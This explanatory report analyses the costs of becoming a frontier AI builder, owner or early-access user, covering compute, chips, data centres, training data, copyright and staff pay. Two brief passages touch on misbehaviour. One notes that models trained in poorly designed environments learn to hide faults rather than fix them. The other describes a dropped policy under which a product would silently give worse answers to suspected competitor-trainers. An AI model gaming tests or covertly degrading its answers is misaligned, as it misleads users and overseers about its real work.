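# The cost of joining the small group that controls frontier AI

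## What would a newcomer be joining?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it. A handful of companies and research laboratories build such models, according to *Leading AI companies*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Investors own shares in those companies, and some shares carry votes. Selected organisations may also run a new model before the public can, or with fewer restrictions.

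The frontier group consists of builders, owners with votes, and users given access to restricted models. A newcomer could seek any of these positions, but holding one does not mean holding the others. A bank may use a restricted model and have no say in what its maker trains next. A pension fund that owns shares in that maker may have neither access to the model nor enough votes to influence the company's decisions.

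### Who builds frontier models

There is no official register of frontier AI builders. Outsiders count them either by their models' test scores or by how much computing power they use, and the two methods give different counts.

The strictest count rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI lists 23 models that were the best of their kind on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. (It keeps separate lists for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for earlier ones.) OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built 14 of the 23. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini, built five, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, built four. Nobody else is on the list. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, as Hong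 (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The group gains two members if it is defined by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: the three above, Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok models. Test scores give some support for including Meta and SpaceXAI. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both companies as closing the gap on OpenAI and Anthropic after a long time in the second tier.

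The case for ending the list at five companies is weaker than the case for including the first three. In mid-August the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, ahead of SpaceX's Grok 4.6 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 155.2, though the error margins overlap. Alibaba's best model also scored slightly above both. Meta and SpaceX therefore differ from the best Chinese laboratories more in their resources than in their results so far. However, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A fair list for December 2026 clearly includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adds Meta and SpaceX on a looser standard, and leaves Moonshot just outside.

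The order within the list changes quickly. On 4 September the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Google seventh among laboratories, behind Moonshot and another Chinese firm, Z.ai. By the end of that month Google was back in the top three, and on 28 October its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later Google was third again. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Google's newest model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

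Some of this movement comes from how the models are measured. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its index on 27 October, and the index now weights office work, coding, science and general knowledge equally. The top model can also differ from test to test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks. A newcomer would be paying for membership of the group, which is steadier than rank within it.

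### How a frontier model is made and used

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model produces useful text. Researchers begin by training many smaller or shorter-lived models to find out which designs, data and training methods work. Most of these models never reach customers.

The company then commits a large block of chips to a final training run, which produces the model it means to release. During this run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better.

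Later training turns this general predictor into something people can use. The company shows the model examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. This stage has grown in importance. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

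After training a model, which is a one-off expense, the company runs it to answer requests or do work. Engineers call this inference, and it costs money every time somebody uses the model.

All of these stages consume compute, short for computing power. People in the industry measure it in three ways:

- **Operations.** One operation is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. An H100, the chip from Nvidia that serves as the common yardstick, manages roughly 10¹⁵ a second at its peak, so one H100 working alone would need more than 650 years.
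- **Chips.** Companies own a mixture of makes and generations, and analysts convert the mixture into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the processors known as TPUs. Epoch counts them as two million H100-equivalents, or two and a half each. With one million H100-equivalents, a laboratory could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.
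- **Electric power.** The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, about the demand of a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Power capacity is the easiest of these to observe from outside, but it understates growth in computing power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the power capacity of OpenAI's chips rose almost tenfold, while Epoch estimates that their computing power rose about 17-fold.

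### What each position allows

A builder decides what to train, how the model should behave, whether to release it and to whom. In the autumn of 2026, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon and then Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users before the public. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a more controversial case, an Anthropic policy under which a product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. A newcomer would gain the power to make such decisions, which only builders have.

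A company can build frontier AI without owning the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Some suppliers are also rivals. Anthropic rents from Google, and both rent capacity from SpaceX. A builder's freedom is therefore limited, because its suppliers may want the same chips for their own models.

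Governments set limits too. Digital Applied (2026), a website that compares AI products, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later under US export-control requirements.

An owner holds shares in a builder. Any share gives a claim on the company's value, but its influence depends on the votes attached to it and on who holds the remaining votes. Even an owner whose votes count has only indirect influence, because shareholders usually elect directors, who appoint the managers who decide what to train. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each sit inside a much larger company, so an investor who wants a stake in one of them also has to buy into the advertising or rocket business around it.

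An admitted user can run the model, often for the same tasks as the builder's own staff. The user sends requests to the model on computers that the builder controls or rents, but never receives its parameters. Access therefore ends when the builder withdraws it or a government orders a halt, as customers of Fable 5 found in June. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may copy and run, does not face that risk but gets a weaker model. Epoch finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average.

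Early use can still matter a great deal, as software security shows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic let only partners in Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview. In mid-June, this model solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then open to everyone, solved 88.6 per cent, failing almost twice as often. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos, along with signs that AI was finding such flaws in large numbers.

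The timing alone does not prove that Mythos found them, but early access still clearly benefits a partner. A model that can find a flaw for a program's owner can also find it for an attacker, and whoever runs the model first can repair its own systems before others have a comparable tool. A partner gets this benefit without a vote or any influence over the model's builder.

The lead also does not last long. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after its release, but that no model since has led for much more than three months. A few weeks of early access can therefore cover much of the time that a model is the best available. Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking while only selected users could run it, and less than three weeks later two competitors had passed it.

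### What "the cost of a frontier model" can mean

Published figures for the cost of a model differ by a factor of thousands, largely because they measure different things.

The smallest cost figures are for a final training run, and they usually leave out earlier experiments, the salaries of the people who ran them and failed runs. Willison (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Moonshot spent $4.6 million to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a figure CNBC could not verify. Even if the figure is right, it is for a model that was somewhat behind the frontier of its day and was trained with about a fifth of the operations used for GPT-4.

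Those omissions are large. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other research, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference. If experiments kept their share of research and development compute, final training runs used less than a quarter of the total. Konwinski, who counts everything that goes into a new version of a frontier model, puts the cost in the billions of dollars.

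A laboratory's yearly spending is larger still. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of about $40 billion a year. This overstates the cost of making a model, since part of the money goes to serving customers, who pay for the service. It is closer to the cost of being a builder, because a company with no customers would have to fund its research some other way.

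A newcomer would also have to commit to rising spending to stay in the group. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch finds that the cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold a year and that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. On that trend, if a frontier training run costs $1 billion when a newcomer starts building a data centre, a frontier run will cost about $12 billion by the time it opens. A newcomer that raised only enough to train today's frontier model would therefore end up with a model behind the frontier.

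The relevant figure depends on what the newcomer wants to do. For producing one good model, it is the cost of the training run and the experiments behind it. A newcomer that wants to join the frontier group as a builder has to look at spending commitments, because the frontier is defined by the best models at a given date and a company that stops spending soon drops out. Owners and admitted users face different kinds of prices.

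| Position | What it allows | What it does not give | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Deciding what to train, how the model behaves and who may use it | Freedom from governments, chip suppliers and landlords | Heavy spending on compute, data and staff, committed years ahead and renewed with each generation |
| Owner | A claim on the builder's value, and sometimes a vote | Direct control of training, or any right to run unreleased models | The purchase price of shares, and more for votes that count, if anyone will sell them |
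| Admitted user | Running the model early or with fewer restrictions | The parameters, a say in what comes next, or a guarantee of continued access | Fees for use, plus meeting the builder's conditions for admission |

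## How much computing power does a builder need, and what does it cost?

Analysts estimate a builder's compute costs by pricing the final training run, adding up everything the builder spends on computing in a year, or counting the chips it uses and calculating what they would cost.

### The price of a single run

A detailed public method for pricing a run comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They studied 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Their method starts from the fact that a run does not use up the chips. The company still has them afterwards, although they are worth less, so the run should bear only the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Accountants call this an amortised cost. The calculation has four steps:

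1. **Price one chip as installed.** Take the chip's purchase price and multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, such as memory, ordinary processors and the seller's markup. Multiply again by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers together.
2. **Reduce that price for age.** Newer chips offer more computing per dollar, so older ones lose value. The method divides the price by 10 to the power of 0.14 for each year since the chip became available. A chip that is one year old when the run starts is worth about 72 per cent of its original price.
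3. **Charge the run for its use.** Multiply the number of chips by the hours they run, and divide by the 8,760 hours in a year to get chip-years. Then multiply by the chip's value at the start and by 0.32, the yearly rate at which it is losing value at that point.
4. **Add electricity.** Multiply the chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it really draws, the data centre's overhead for cooling and distribution, and the price of electricity.

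Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 25,000 chips that cost $10,000 each and came out a year earlier. With servers and networking, each chip costs about $20,200 to install, or $504 million for the whole cluster. By the start of the run, each is worth about $14,600. The run takes 6,164 chip-years. Multiplying that by $14,600 and by 0.32 gives a cost of about $29 million before electricity, compared with the $504 million the company spent on the cluster.

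The same gap appears in real estimates. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million and the cost of buying its hardware at $800 million. The run for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $30 million. The amortised cost is the right figure for judging whether a model was worth training, since the chips went on to do other work. However, a newcomer that wants to own its chips has to pay the full hardware cost before it can train anything.

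On average, chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of hardware and energy for a run, the rest of the server 29 per cent, networking 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. For four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments and staff. With those included, hardware made up between 47 and 64 per cent of the total, energy between 2 and 6 per cent, and researchers' pay and shares the rest.

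They checked their results by pricing the same runs at the rates cloud companies charge for chips. The cloud estimates were about twice as high on average, because public rental prices include the provider's profit and leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate. But both methods gave nearly the same growth rate. The cost of a run rose 2.4-fold a year by the first method, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and 2.5-fold by the second. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the cost estimate for any single model.

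These figures stop at 2023, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training of closed frontier models have been thin since early 2025. Any current figure is an extrapolation. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run in December 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. At Epoch AI's more recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would cost about $4.4 billion. A range of $1 billion to $4 billion is reasonable for a final run at the frontier today, but nobody outside the laboratories can confirm it.

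### What laboratories pay in a year

Laboratories' yearly costs are better documented, because Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its finances. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and amended it a week later to add third-quarter figures.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent more than that in the third quarter alone, $9.863 billion, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Sacra also reports that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute expense, which implies that Anthropic spent roughly $3.4 billion in the first quarter, $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third.

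Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, and at the third-quarter rate it now spends that much every four days. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You finds that the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

The latest quarter overstates the long-run price of this much computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended prospectus as saying that $5.0 billion went on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. That is about half of the quarter's bill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its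 own dedicated infrastructure comes into use.

The premium for short-term compute is not public. If it was 50 per cent, the same capacity on long contracts would have cost about $8.2 billion in the quarter, or $33 billion a year instead of nearly $40 billion. A newcomer in a hurry would pay the higher price for everything, because it would have no old contracts to bring down the average.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025, and suspects it includes a large premium.

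OpenAI still spends more. Media reports put its cloud computing bill for 2025 at $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it plans to spend $50 billion in 2026. OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, so the evidence is less direct. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors, cites an audited statement obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times. The statement shows total costs of $34 billion in 2025, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for other things, but the amount roughly matches the reported cloud bill.

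Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in cloud spending. In 2024 and 2025 its cloud bill was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. If Anthropic spends no more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, its bill for the year will be about $29 billion, or nearly 60 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend.

### How much of the bill trains the final model

Final training runs account for only a small part of these yearly bills. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish accounts for their share sales in January 2026.

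| Spending in 2025 | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for inference | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

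The two Chinese columns rest on published accounts. Anthropic's is less certain, because Epoch built it from news reports of the company's projections late in 2025 and calculated the inference bill from a reported profit margin. The prospectus gives some reason to trust it, since those projections assumed 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion and Sacra gives $4.585 billion.

The top row combines experiments and final runs, which the accounts do not separate. Experiments probably take the larger share, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. This was already true of GPT-4 in 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of its whole development was about $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run. They had little evidence, so they allowed for total development compute of 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

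If Anthropic also spent less than half of its research compute on final runs, the final runs it completed in 2025 cost less than about $2 billion in total. That would be under a third of its compute bill and about a fifth of its total spending. The share for any one model would be smaller. A newcomer that could afford only one final run would have no money left for the research needed to do it well.

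The other large item is inference, which grows with the number of customers. Anthropic spent 40 per cent of its compute money on inference in 2025, compared with 21 per cent at MiniMax and 5 per cent at Z.ai, which had much less revenue. A newcomer would at first be more like Z.ai and use almost all of its compute for research. It would spend less on compute than an established builder with the same research programme, but it would have little revenue to cover the cost.

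### How many chips the builders use

Spending figures depend on contracts and accounting, so it helps to count chips too. The best public estimates of the chips in use at the five richest developers come from Epoch AI, which gives a range for each. The last column of the table uses Epoch's central estimates to show each developer's share of the world's working AI chips, which totaled 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

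| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |
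| All five | 6.1 million | | 38–51% |

The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running if chips start work three months after sale, or 12 million if they take six months. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

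The width of each range depends on what the company has disclosed. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates the number of chips from this by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. For Anthropic, Epoch relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and on the roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon site in Indiana.

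Google's and Meta's compute for AI development is the hardest to estimate. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of all those sold, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. It uses some of the rest to recommend videos and place advertisements. Meta owned about 2.3 million and has similar competing uses. Google DeepMind may therefore have had more compute than OpenAI, or much less.

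The table also leaves out some chips that run the builders' models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own computers, and counting those chips could raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent, or 50 per cent at most. There is a good case for leaving them out, because OpenAI does not control them and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, has received no share of the revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026.

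OpenAI's chip count and spending give a rough price for computing power. It had about 390,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 and 1.74 million at the end, so it used a little over a million on average if its stock grew steadily. It spent $16 billion that year, so each H100-equivalent cost about $15,000 for the year, or $1.70 an hour. At that price, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would have paid about $9 billion a year to rent its December 2025 stock. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly chip rental prices had since risen, by about 30 per cent in 2026.

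Much of the half of the world's compute that the five do not use is already in use for other work, and the leaders are taking a growing share. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To illustrate what happens if the leaders keep growing faster than the total, Epoch supposes that two companies hold a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the total triples. They would hold two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths within five.

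### A worked example: one gigawatt

A builder that owns rather than rents its hardware pays a very large sum at the start and modest running costs afterwards. A typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and fit out, and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Comparing this with a rental bill requires converting the $38 billion into a yearly cost.

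Dividing by the number of years the equipment lasts would be too generous, because money tied up in a data centre could have earned a return elsewhere. Analysts instead multiply the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back each year to recover both the money and a normal return on it. For an asset that lasts *n* years and a required return of *r*, the standard formula is:

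factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

An asset that lasts five years has a factor of 0.20 if the required return is zero and 0.24 if it is 6.5 per cent. The factor is lower for assets that last longer.

Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks, which wear out or become outdated quickly, and 0.13 for buildings, which last much longer. Its totals are consistent with about $25 billion for servers and networks and $13 billion for the buildings, substations and other works. The yearly cost then comes out as follows:

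- **Servers and networks:** $25 billion × 0.24 = $6.0 billion
- **Buildings and other works:** $13 billion × 0.13 = $1.7 billion
- **Running costs:** $0.9 billion

The sum is $8.6 billion, and Epoch's own model, with less rounding, gives $8.5 billion. Servers alone account for 60 per cent of it.

Electricity makes up only 7 per cent of the total yearly cost. Epoch assumes that the equipment draws 71 per cent of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On those assumptions, a builder would use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of $590 million. Getting a connection to enough power is much harder than paying for the electricity.

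The most important assumption is how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI finds that the cost rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The purchase price is the same in both cases, but with a three-year life the owner has less than half as long to earn it back.

There is no agreed figure for a chip's useful life. A chip may work for seven years, but at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, it would be worth only about 38 per cent of its purchase price after three years and 10 per cent after seven. A company with many customers can move old chips from training to inference and keep earning from them. A newcomer without customers has less use for old chips, so it should plan on a figure nearer $13 billion than $7 billion.

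Epoch previously estimated the yearly cost at $10.8 million per megawatt, equal to $10.8 billion for a gigawatt, based on a 100-megawatt facility with H100 servers. Its new estimate assumes a one-gigawatt facility with Nvidia's later GB200 servers and uses newer prices for several other items. The estimated cost per megawatt is 21 per cent lower. The cost per unit of computing fell by more, because the newer servers do more work with the same power.

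The model describes a large cloud company that buys power from the grid, borrows at ordinary rates and often gets tax relief. A newcomer would probably pay more for power, more interest and more tax. Lenders would see it as a greater risk, and it would have to build its own power station if the local grid could not supply a gigawatt.

Renting costs more than owning. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts over 2025, if it grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9. Its $16 billion bill was therefore roughly $13 billion per gigawatt, about 50% more than the $8.5 billion in the ownership model. The figures are not perfectly comparable, since OpenAI used many older chips and may measure its power differently, but renting should cost more because the landlord needs a profit and bears the risk that the chips will lose their value.

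### A builder's yearly compute bill now

The different methods give fairly similar estimates of what the leaders pay. Anthropic's third-quarter spending is equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each will have five to six gigawatts by the end of the year. That capacity would cost each company $43 billion to $51 billion a year to own, at $8.5 billion per gigawatt, or more than $60 billion a year to rent at the price OpenAI paid in 2025. Their bills are therefore likely to be higher in 2027 even if neither company adds more chips.

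A builder may not need to spend as much as the leaders do. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent on research compute at a rate of about $370 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent, and in early September 2026 it ranked above Google on one index of model quality. This is the best evidence that model quality doesn't depend only on money, but it is weaker than it looks, because the spending figure is from more than a year before the ranking and Google was back in the top three within weeks. Chinese laboratories have come close to the frontier on much smaller budgets, but they have not led it.

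The chips SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 would have cost about $9 billion a year to rent. Its models trailed those of the three leading laboratories in 2026, and SpaceX is trying to expand one of its two main data centres to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A budget of around $10 billion a year is enough to compete, but no company has recently joined the leaders with so little.

A newcomer could save money by not paying for inference until it had customers. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute and 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Applying those shares to this year's bills gives about $25 billion for research. The real figure may be closer to $20 billion, since both companies' sales have grown very quickly and inference has probably taken a larger share. A newcomer that wants to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 therefore faces a compute bill of between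 $20 billion a year for research alone and $50 billion a year for research and a large customer business.

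## What do training data and expert staff cost?

A newcomer that can pay $20 billion or more a year for compute also needs training data and expert staff, which cost much less. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about a sixth as much on pay as on compute, and the largest known copyright settlement over training data equaled only two weeks of that compute spending. But some data come only from having customers, and some know-how exists only among people who already work for a frontier AI developer.

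### Text from the public web

The first stage of training uses trillions of words, most of which builders copy from public websites. The non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of web pages. A newcomer must pay for storage and for engineers to remove duplicates and junk, but not for the text itself.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what builders would have to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch. It assumes that a writer types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A writer would then produce 1,800 words an hour, so a thousand words would cost about $2.14 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion.

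They applied this rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and found that the text for each would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. If GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, its text would have cost about $12 billion.

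The wage and typing speed are deliberately low. At this rate, the text of the *Encyclopedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas the publisher spent $32 million on its 15th edition before printing. But the cost of writing text again is a poor guide to its market price, because web text already exists and its owners may accept far less than it would cost to replace.

The estimate is more useful for judging who could pay if the law required it. Of ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would have owed more than a tenth of their yearly revenue, including three that would have owed more than their entire revenue. Such a rule would favour established builders, which now have large revenues, over a newcomer with none. A newcomer could instead use text that is out of copyright or free to reuse. Researchers have assembled collections of such text containing hundreds of billions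 to trillions of words, but these collections differ greatly from ordinary web text, and nobody has yet settled how best to train on them.

### Books and the courts

The best-documented price for books comes from a lawsuit. In July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco approved a settlement under which Anthropic pays authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (AP, 2026). Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the final $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

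Anthropic is paying the settlement because of how it got the books. William Alsup, the first judge in the case, found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. He also accepted its practice of buying printed books and scanning them. Buying the 482,000 books at $30 each would have cost less than $15 million, about a hundredth of the settlement. If other courts agree with Alsup, a newcomer can get books cheaply by buying them and keeping proof of purchase.

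Copyright claims could add billions of dollars to the cost of training data. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and await a ruling on whether OpenAI's use of them was fair. US law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work that qualifies. If OpenAI were found to have infringed all 10.8 million works and all of them qualified, it would owe at least $8.1 billion. That would be an extreme outcome, and the US government supports OpenAI's side. Authors are also waiting for a decision in a parallel case, according to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026).

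Anthropic's IPO prospectus defends the company's practices but warns investors of possible copyright liability on a novel issue (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Losing in court would probably hurt newcomers more than established developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay damages out of revenue from models they have already trained, while a newcomer would have to pay for its text before it had anything to sell.

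### Licensed archives

Publishers and websites also sell access to their archives, and some of the prices are public:

- **Reddit** disclosed in its 2024 prospectus that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.
- **News Corp**, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, the newspaper reported in 2024. Part of this takes the form of credits for using OpenAI's technology.
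- **The New York Times** receives $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 2025.
- **HarperCollins** offered its authors $2,500 a book in 2024, half of the $5,000 that an AI company would pay for a three-year licence.

The three large contracts together cost no more than about $175 million a year, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in two days. Some of that money pays for the right to show articles in a chatbot's answers, so the training rights alone cost less. Archives are among the easiest data for a newcomer to buy, because most owners will sell the same text several times. Reddit, for example, has licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI.

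Kandpal and Raffel's figures also differ from market prices in both directions. A 70,000-word novel costs $150 at their rate but $5,000 under the HarperCollins offer. At HarperCollins's price per word, a trillion words would cost about $70 billion, and no builder pays anything like that for its whole training set. Builders pay well for a small amount of good text and take the rest from the web for free.

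### Expert work and practice environments

The later stages of training need material that nobody has published, so builders hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult questions, model answers and marking schemes. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for data work in 2023. Expert work now costs more. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid these professionals more than $85 an hour on average and over $1.5 million a day in total, or about $550 million a year.

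Builders also need practice environments for reinforcement learning, which set tasks and score the model's attempts. An environment for programming might contain accounting software with a bug, an instruction to fix it, and tests to check the repair.

Much of the money goes into writing tasks that are hard enough and tests that the model cannot pass by cheating. If the tests accept a fix that only hides the fault, the model learns to hide faults. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these training environments over the following year.

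A newcomer can buy both expert work and environments from independent companies that sell to any developer. It cannot avoid the cost by training on a rival model's answers, known as distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, so even laboratories that use distillation will probably have to build environments and do this training themselves.

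### Records of use

Established builders also get data from their users, a source that newcomers lack. When people use a model, they show what they wanted and whether they got it. For example, a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested change, and a student rephrases a question because the first answer didn't help. With permission, a builder can turn these reactions into training examples. It can also see which tasks its model fails most often and pay experts to write more examples of those tasks.

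Nobody sells records like these on the scale that the leaders have. Researchers have published smaller collections, such as WildChat, from volunteers who agreed to share their chatbot conversations. The leaders' own supply is also limited, because many business customers do not let a builder train on their work.

Attracting users does not have to be ruinously expensive. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and earned $53 million in revenue, according to Epoch AI, so its revenue more than covered the computing its customers used. But a newcomer needs a good model before many people will use it, and the records it collects will come mostly from simpler tasks that a weaker model can handle. The size of this disadvantage is unknown, but several Chinese laboratories have come within months of the frontier with far fewer paying customers than OpenAI or Anthropic.

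### How many people, and how much they earn

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Each cost the company an average of $106,920 a month, or almost $1.3 million a year, according to Kabir's calculation from the amended prospectus (*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). The average covers sales, legal and office staff as well as researchers.

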